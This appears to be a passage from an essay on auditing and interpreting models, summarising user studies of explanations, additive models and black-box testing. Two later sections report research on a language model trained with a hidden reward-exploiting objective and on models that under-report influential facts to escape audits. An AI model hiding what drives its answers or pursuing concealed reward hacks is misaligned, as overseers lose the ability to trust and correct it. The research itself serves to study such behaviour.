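| Experiment | People | Conditions | Effect of visible weights on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
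| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse by 0.2 standard deviations |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole US | Worse by 0.3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants estimated each price before they saw the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Worse by 0.4 without the warning, no clear difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people failed to notice the odd combination of rooms because the weights gave them too much information. Another possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, people who understood the model had just predicted the excessive price it would give. But the harm remained in the fourth experiment, which left out that step, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

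These experiments tested members of the public on one simple model, with little at stake. The researchers themselves audited the model successfully. They found its weakness by looking at its large weight for bathrooms, and designed the three-bathroom apartment to exploit it. They say this would have been harder with a black box. Readable weights helped people looking for cases the model would get wrong, but not people trying to price an apartment. An organisation could therefore have specialists read the model before anyone uses it, and give everyday users warnings about unusual cases instead of a display of weights.

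### What makes an explanation slow to read

Complexity penalties usually count whatever is easy to count, such as rules or decision-tree leaves. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured which kinds of complexity readers find difficult. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed answers from 367, having excluded most of the others for failing practice questions. The rules described which food or medicine suited imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on existing knowledge. Participants worked out an answer from the rules, checked a suggested answer, or decided whether changing one fact would make a correct suggestion wrong or a wrong one correct.

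Each extra line added about one second to the response time, and each extra term in a rule's conclusion added about two. A new concept, such as a named combination of conditions, added about six. Repeating the same condition in more lines had no clear effect. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed. Participants were slower and less accurate when asked about changing a fact than when asked to work out the answer. This is a problem for auditors, who often need to ask what would happen if something were different.

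The result for new concepts complicates the case for short descriptions. Naming a combination of conditions that a theory uses repeatedly can make the theory shorter, so Bengio's learner would tend to do it. But participants were 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules defined concepts by name than when they repeated the conditions in full. The participants were new readers, and each named concept appeared only twice outside its definition. Someone who used the same concept every day would probably get faster. Still, a penalty that matched these readers' time would be several times larger for a new concept than for another line.

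The length test used rule sets of at most ten lines, so it doesn't show whether people stay accurate with hundreds of lines. If each line still added one second, a 1,000-line set would take about 17 minutes per question, and few people would read it that carefully.

#### Experts also misread plots

Training in machine learning doesn't necessarily prevent people from misreading explanations. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about plots from additive models and from SHAP, a post hoc method that divides a prediction among its inputs. The data scientists often trusted the plots too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed.

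Explanations can also increase trust in a model without increasing understanding. Dembinsky and colleagues cite research from 2021 in which people trusted predictions more readily when they came with an explanation, often without examining the explanation carefully. In 2022, Julius Adebayo and colleagues reported that several post hoc explanation methods were ineffective at revealing that an image classifier relied on an irrelevant clue when users didn't know what the clue was. These methods are therefore least useful for finding unexpected faults.

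### Checking a thousand parts

Suppose a model has 1,000 parts, and a reader judges each part correctly 99% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of judging every part correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The reader will make ten mistakes on average. The parts also form 499,500 pairs that might interact, and checking every pair for one minute would take about four working years.

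Part-by-part checking is more useful than the first figure makes it look. If only one part is faulty, a reader who recognises faults 99% of the time will probably find it, and will also flag about ten sound parts by mistake, which can be checked again. Adding a second reader would raise the chance of getting all 1,000 judgements right to about 90% if the two readers made mistakes independently and resolved every disagreement correctly. But in practice, a label that misleads one reader will often mislead the other.

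Interactions between parts are harder to audit. Parts that look harmless separately may do harm together, as Nanda objected about neurons, and checking each part twice would not reveal this.

The structure of an additive model avoids most of this work. The pneumonia model had 1,035 possible pairs of inputs but included terms for only ten of them. A reader can ignore the other 1,025 pairs, because the model adds the effects of the two inputs without any interaction between them. With 56 terms to check instead of 1,000, the chance of judging all of them correctly is about 57%. A mistake about one graph also has a limited effect, because that graph can change a patient's score only by the range of its values.

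Small terms can still add up. If a patient's risk starts at 10% and 30 graphs each raise the score by only 0.1, together they raise the score by 3 and the risk to 69%. Nobody would worry about any one of these graphs, so an auditor also has to look at whole predictions.

For some properties, such as monotonicity, checking each part is enough. If no graph in an additive model shows risk rising with income, whatever the other inputs are, total risk can't rise with income either. If software can prove this for each graph, the reader's 1% error rate no longer matters. Fairness between groups can't be checked this way, because small effects that each look acceptable can add up to a large difference.

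A model is also easier to audit when its parts have few connections. If each of 1,000 parts connects directly to at most five others, people have at most 2,500 direct connections to check, instead of 499,500 possible pairs. But effects can travel through several connections, and a connection may carry more information than its label implies, which is called leakage. Modular structure therefore makes an audit manageable only when people know everything that passes between the parts and how the parts combine.

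Even an additive model can become too large to check. Caruana and colleagues built one with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Instead of going through all the terms, they examined predictions for three patients, showing the six most important terms for each. They say fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient, so a doctor can reasonably check one prediction. But checking individual predictions hardly tests the model as a whole, because a fault may affect only patients whose predictions nobody examines.

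### Auditing models that nobody can read

Auditors can test an opaque model by changing its inputs and observing its answers. This doesn't rely on an explanation that they could misunderstand. If a model passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests, an auditor can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 cases of the same kind. The result doesn't cover other kinds of cases. Somebody also has to know what counts as a failure. For example, in the pneumonia project, a low predicted risk for an asthmatic patient would have passed.

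In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study what happens when auditors can run only a few tests. They ask a language model which facts influenced its answer, then replace one fact at a time to see whether the answer changes. In one example, the model chooses between two job candidates. If replacing "White man" with "Asian woman" never changes the choice, the test shows no influence from identity.

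Changing one fact at a time can miss facts that work together. Suppose a model rejects any candidate who is over 50 or often late. For a candidate who is both, removing either fact leaves the rejection in place, so the test shows no influence from either. Testing every combination would reveal the rule, but 20 facts have about a million combinations.

Zhang and colleagues show that auditors can reward under-reporting if they save tests by checking only the facts that the model reports as important. Each audit uses only a few tests, so its estimate is noisy and even a truthful report loses some points by chance. If replacing a fact changes the answer half the time and the auditor tries three replacements, a truthful report of 0.5 has an expected penalty of about 0.08. A model that reports no influence from any fact avoids this penalty because it is never audited.

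Auditors can reserve some checks for facts they choose independently of the model's report. When Zhang and colleagues tested five commercial language models, the models switched almost completely between hiding influences and reporting them truthfully as the audit rule changed. But the researchers had stated the rewards explicitly, so the experiments don't show that models would discover this strategy during ordinary training.

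#### Searching for a planted flaw

Another way to evaluate audits is to plant a flaw and see whether auditors find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known errors in the systems that score models' answers during training. They asked four teams, who didn't know the objective, to investigate the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, did not find it.

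This is evidence that auditors benefit from more than conversation with a model, but it comes from only four teams and one flaw. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, we can't tell how much reading the network's internals helped. The auditors also knew there was a flaw to find, whereas in an ordinary audit there may be none. A fuller test would include some models without a planted flaw, to measure false alarms, and would give some teams the weights without the training data.

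### Measuring the decisions that explanations improve

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes judging an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. The evaluator specifies the possible actions, the facts that determine which action is best, and a score for each outcome. In one example, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, while no biopsy always scores an illustrative 0.5.

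Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of patients have the disease. Without any information about individual patients, the best policy is never to perform a biopsy, which scores 0.5. Now suppose a scan identifies a fifth of the patients as high-risk, of whom 90% have the disease, while 15% of the rest have it. Performing biopsies only on the high-risk group scores

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

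The most that anyone can gain from the scan is therefore 0.08. If doctors average 0.53 with the scan and a model's prediction, and 0.55 when they also get an explanation, the explanation adds 0.02. This is a quarter of the possible gain from the scan, and two fifths of the 0.05 that the doctors were still missing.

Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner would gain nothing from an explanation calculated from the input and the prediction, since a reasoner who has both already has all the information it contains. Such an explanation is valuable only because real people overlook or misuse information they already have. Evaluators should therefore measure how well people decide without the explanation before testing whether it helps.

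Guo and colleagues applied this method to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting the words that influenced a model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words also raised it by 7 points, perhaps because it made people read more carefully. An explanation can therefore improve decisions without being faithful, so researchers need to test faithfulness separately.

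In the other experiment, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive. They were already good at this, and the explanations changed their accuracy by −2 to +1 points. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this, because people's own judgements already reflected most of the information the explanations could provide. They also cite a meta-analysis of 370 results on decisions made with AI assistance, in which explanations did not significantly improve decisions overall.

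They then tried a simple audit inspired by the exercise at Anthropic. They trained one network on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them. The auditor saw an input text and the most important sparse autoencoder features, and had to tell which kind of network it was examining. The auditor was a language model, so the test isn't direct evidence about people. Its accuracy didn't clearly improve with one or two features, but rose by 2 points with three and by 4 points with five. The top three features already contained nearly all the information an ideal auditor could have used, so the main limitation was the auditor's ability to interpret them.
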